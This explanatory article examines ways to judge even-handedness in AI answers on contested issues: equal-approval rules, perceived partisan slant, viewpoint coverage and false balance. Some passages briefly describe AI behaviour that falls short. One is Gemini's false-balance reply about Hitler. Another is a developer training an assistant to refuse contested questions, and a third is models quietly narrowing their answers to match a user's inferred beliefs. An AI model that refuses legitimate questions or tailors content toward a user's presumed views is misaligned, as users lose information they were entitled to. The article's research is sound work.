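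The refusal and the four-view answer have no gap, but they are not on the frontier because both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer, which gives each side one paragraph. That answer wins because it has the smallest gap of the three answers on the frontier.

Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only as the other's falls, so if answers can vary smoothly, the two are equal at exactly one point. That point also maximises the approval of whichever side approves less, which Stray and colleagues compare to the philosopher John Rawls's approach to inequality. Like the Borda count, the rule tends to favour answers that few people dislike over answers that one side loves.

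### What each side approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 20 American issues. These include abortion and the death penalty, but most are policy questions such as carbon taxes and school vouchers, and none concerns euthanasia. They used a standard survey question to divide people into two sides on each issue. On abortion, one side wanted it legal in all or most cases and the other wanted it illegal in all or most cases. The researchers then adapted Reddit posts into ten questions per issue, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan.

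Each of these 200 prompts received eight answers of about 150 words, making 1,600 in total. Five were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, with extended reasoning turned off. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length and ended with the trade-offs.

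The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". In the table, the gap is conservatives' approval minus liberals', and the last column shows how often each answer had maximum equal approval among the eight.

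| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 10% of issues |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 | 0% |
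| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 60% |

The balanced answer came out best on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's default had the same average gap but never came out best, because on 19 issues some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok's default also leaned towards liberals on abortion and towards conservatives on deportation, which its even average hides. The other four defaults were more popular with liberals, GPT's most of all. Newer models have replaced all five, so these leans may have changed.

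The score of 0.68 is an average rating, not the share of people who approved. On this scale, 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing, so participants on average approved of the balanced answer only mildly. They were also rating answers to a stranger's question. Someone who had asked about their own situation might have less patience with the other side's case.

People gave the highest approval to answers that argued for their own side, but replacing these with the balanced answer reduced approval by less than 10% on average. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2%. Many people evidently recognise an answer as fair even when they would have preferred one that agreed with them.

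Abortion was an exception, with conservatives' approval falling by 26% when the answer included the other side. Both sides had a paragraph of the same length, so Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may object to a sympathetic paragraph defending it as much as to one defending murder. The overall average therefore overstates how well the balanced format works on abortion, one of the few clearly moral questions in the study.

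### Perceived slant and coverage of viewpoints

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had earlier asked people whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared 24 models with one another on 30 topics, making 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

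In an example from Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture*, people judged an answer from Alibaba's Qwen on whether to abolish the death penalty to be left-leaning, one from Google's Gemini to be neutral and one from Amazon's Nova to be fairly right-leaning. In the same round of tests, which covered models released by late summer 2025, Grok's answers seemed the most left-leaning. Stray and colleagues found no overall lean in Grok, possibly because they tested a later version on different prompts.

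Partisan slant is an imperfect measure of fairness on moral questions. In the approval study, people's views on the death penalty were only loosely related to whether they took the liberal or conservative side on other issues. An answer could therefore seem neutral between the parties and still favour one side of the death penalty debate.

Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers above slanted ones. Participants in the approval study, however, preferred answers that argued for their own side. Both results could be right, because the approval study matched answers to a person's position on each issue, and most participants did not take their usual side on every issue. People judged the answers in both studies, whereas a model does the grading in the companies' own tests of even-handedness. Hall says models' ratings of slant often differ from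 the public's.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of the viewpoints people hold appear in an answer:

coverage = viewpoints the answer represents / all viewpoints found

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, most from the PRISM dataset. Participants wrote their own view on a question, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average. On gun control there were six viewpoints, so an answer that covered only two, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it would raise this to about 0.66.

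Average coverage was only 0.35 to 0.41, depending on the model. On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the score for satisfying only the largest group each time. So even people who held the most common view often judged that the models' answers didn't represent it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, whose members don't always agree on whether an answer represents them.

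The three measures can give different results, as the invented four-view answer on euthanasia shows. It presents the cases for letting any adult choose to die, for allowing only terminally ill people to do so, for banning euthanasia because killing is wrong, and for banning it because vulnerable people might feel pressured. If these are the only viewpoints and all four groups feel represented, the answer has a perfect coverage of 1. If 45% of readers think it leans Democratic, perhaps because of the first view, 25% think it leans Republican and the rest see no lean, its slant is 20 points to the left. Both sides give it 0.64 for approval, so its approval is balanced but lower than the two-paragraph answer's. A developer who wanted to maximise coverage would leave the answer alone, one who wanted to reduce slant would tone down the first view, and one who wanted to increase approval would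 shorten the answer.

This may happen with real models. On 15 questions common to both studies, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage of the seven models compared, though Westwood and colleagues had ranked it the second most slanted. The correlation between neutrality and coverage across the seven was −0.41, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

Stray and colleagues object that adding perspectives to an answer always improves its coverage, even if the answer becomes harder to read. This is true of the formula but less clearly true of the study, where coverage depended on whether participants felt represented. They might not if a long list mentioned their view only briefly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can look more pluralistic by generating views that nobody supports. A researcher should therefore check both what an answer leaves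 out and whether anyone holds the views it includes.

### Approval, evidence and false balance

People can approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues reply that they chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other, which should push models towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future research. This would not work if both sides shared a mistake. For example, if most supporters and opponents of euthanasia misunderstood the current law, neither side would object to an answer that repeated the error.

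False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when they are not. Hall describes how, in February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but developers still have to teach models which questions call for balance.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) relies on senior experts, rather than public approval, to set standards for presenting several sides. The experts wrote separate standards for factual questions, "should" questions, requests to argue for a position and questions with false premises. They also addressed false equivalence between claims with strong and weak evidence. The standards closely follow the norms of government agencies, political institutions and major news organisations, so people who distrust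 those institutions may not accept them as neutral.

Many moral debates involve both values and facts. Whether the state may execute a murderer is a question of values, while whether executions deter murder is a question of fact. An assistant can present both sides of the first question equally well and report the evidence on the second, however one-sided it is. Stray and colleagues doubt that facts and values separate so neatly, because people's values affect which sources they trust. That makes it harder to present the evidence in a way both sides accept, but some evidence is still better than other evidence.

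Evidence can't settle a dispute about rights. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Such reactions were rare, as only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers were very low, and about a tenth of the comments with those ratings complained of false balance. But the rarity of these complaints doesn't show that they are wrong, especially if the people whose rights are at stake are few or absent from the survey. An online panel is unlikely to include prisoners on death row, and it can't include fetuses, which opponents of abortion regard as the victims.

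Stray and colleagues discuss a related objection, that treating two sides equally preserves the imbalance of power between them. They reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives a minority as much weight as the majority. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other to different sources, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. The first reply is a good answer for small groups that the survey recognises as a side, but not for people the survey leaves out.

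They also defend including views that many people find dangerous. If enough people hold a view to create a real controversy, they argue, suppressing it is probably a mistake, because factions shut out of democratic debate are likely to attack democracy. They would allow exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence. Stray's essay bases the argument on the equal dignity of people, not the equal merit of their ideas. This is a strong case for letting people speak, but an assistant that writes a persuasive paragraph for them is also helping them persuade others.

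A duty to present every side can also discourage discussion. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and include contrasting views. Hall notes that critics said networks avoided such issues so they wouldn't have to give everyone airtime. A developer under similar pressure might find it easier to train its assistant to refuse contested questions.

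### Who counts as a side

Dividing people into two sides hides positions that differ from both. The survey question in the approval study groups someone who would allow abortion only in the first weeks of pregnancy with either those who would always allow it or those who would always ban it. It also covers only the law, so both sides could approve of a balanced answer that omits the common view that abortion is wrong but should be legal.

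Stray and colleagues accept that two sides may not be enough, and their rule works with more. To choose which sides to present, they suggest proportionally representative clustering. If there is room for k positions in a population of n people, this method guarantees representation to any group of at least n/k people with similar views, regardless of how good their arguments are. Stray thought it might be practical to consider only three to five groups, in which case a view would need support from between a fifth and a third of the population to be guaranteed a place.

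The result of any rule based on polls depends on whom the researcher surveys. With room for five positions, the rule would guarantee a place for all three of Pew's answers on the morality of abortion in the United States, but for only one in Sweden or Indonesia. An assistant that relied on polls from each user's country might therefore never tell an Indonesian user why many people elsewhere accept abortion.

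Stray would let context decide, in some cases, which views an assistant includes. An assistant needn't normally give the arguments for a flat Earth, but he thinks it should if the user believes the Earth is flat or if an important policy depends on the question. By the same reasoning, an assistant could include a minority view of euthanasia when the user holds it, even if the view is too rare to include in answers to other users. This makes the answer more useful to that user, but the assistant has to know or guess what they believe.

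### Other ways to weigh the sides

An answer can also cover views proportionally instead of equally. The definition of neutrality in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopedias, requires a text to present all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally". Sanger likewise says that giving each side equal space isn't always fair. Proportional coverage prevents a tiny group from taking up half the answer, but it can leave a minority too little room to make its case. If 80% of a country supported legal euthanasia, opponents would get 30 words of a 150-word answer, barely enough to explain why a patient might feel pressured to die. Readers could mistake the short explanation for a weak argument.

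The proportional standard is also hard to apply consistently. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used four language models to score encyclopedia texts for neutrality. All four gave the same score to only 34% of the Wikipedia texts and 14% of the Grokipedia texts, though their scores were usually within one point of each other.

A developer could instead ask a panel of randomly chosen citizens which views deserve a hearing, after giving them time to study the arguments. Unlike a poll, a panel could include a rare view because its members found the reasons for it convincing. But the developer would still have to choose which country or countries the members come from. The panel also couldn't review every question, since, as Stray points out, a widely used assistant faces thousands or millions of controversial ones that nobody foresaw. A panel would therefore be more useful for setting general rules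 than for approving individual answers.

In an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic took the principles for training a model from members of the public, giving outsiders some say over a document that company staff would otherwise write alone. People who disagree about euthanasia might well agree that an assistant should explain both sides fairly, but a rule that everyone accepts may be too vague to settle what counts as a side or when the evidence makes balance misleading. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that the experiment's evaluation didn't directly test whether the method helps a model represent more viewpoints.

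Users could also choose the viewpoints themselves. Someone might ask for the best secular case against euthanasia, or for a Catholic and a Buddhist view of it. This fits the answer to what the user wants to know, instead of giving everyone the same list of sides. A good default still matters, because many people won't choose, and those who do can request only the views they know about.

An assistant that infers which perspective a user wants may also narrow its answer without telling them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints when they had information about the user's beliefs. A user who asks for a Catholic view of euthanasia has chosen a perspective, but one who only mentioned going to Mass earlier in the conversation may have wanted to hear the other side.
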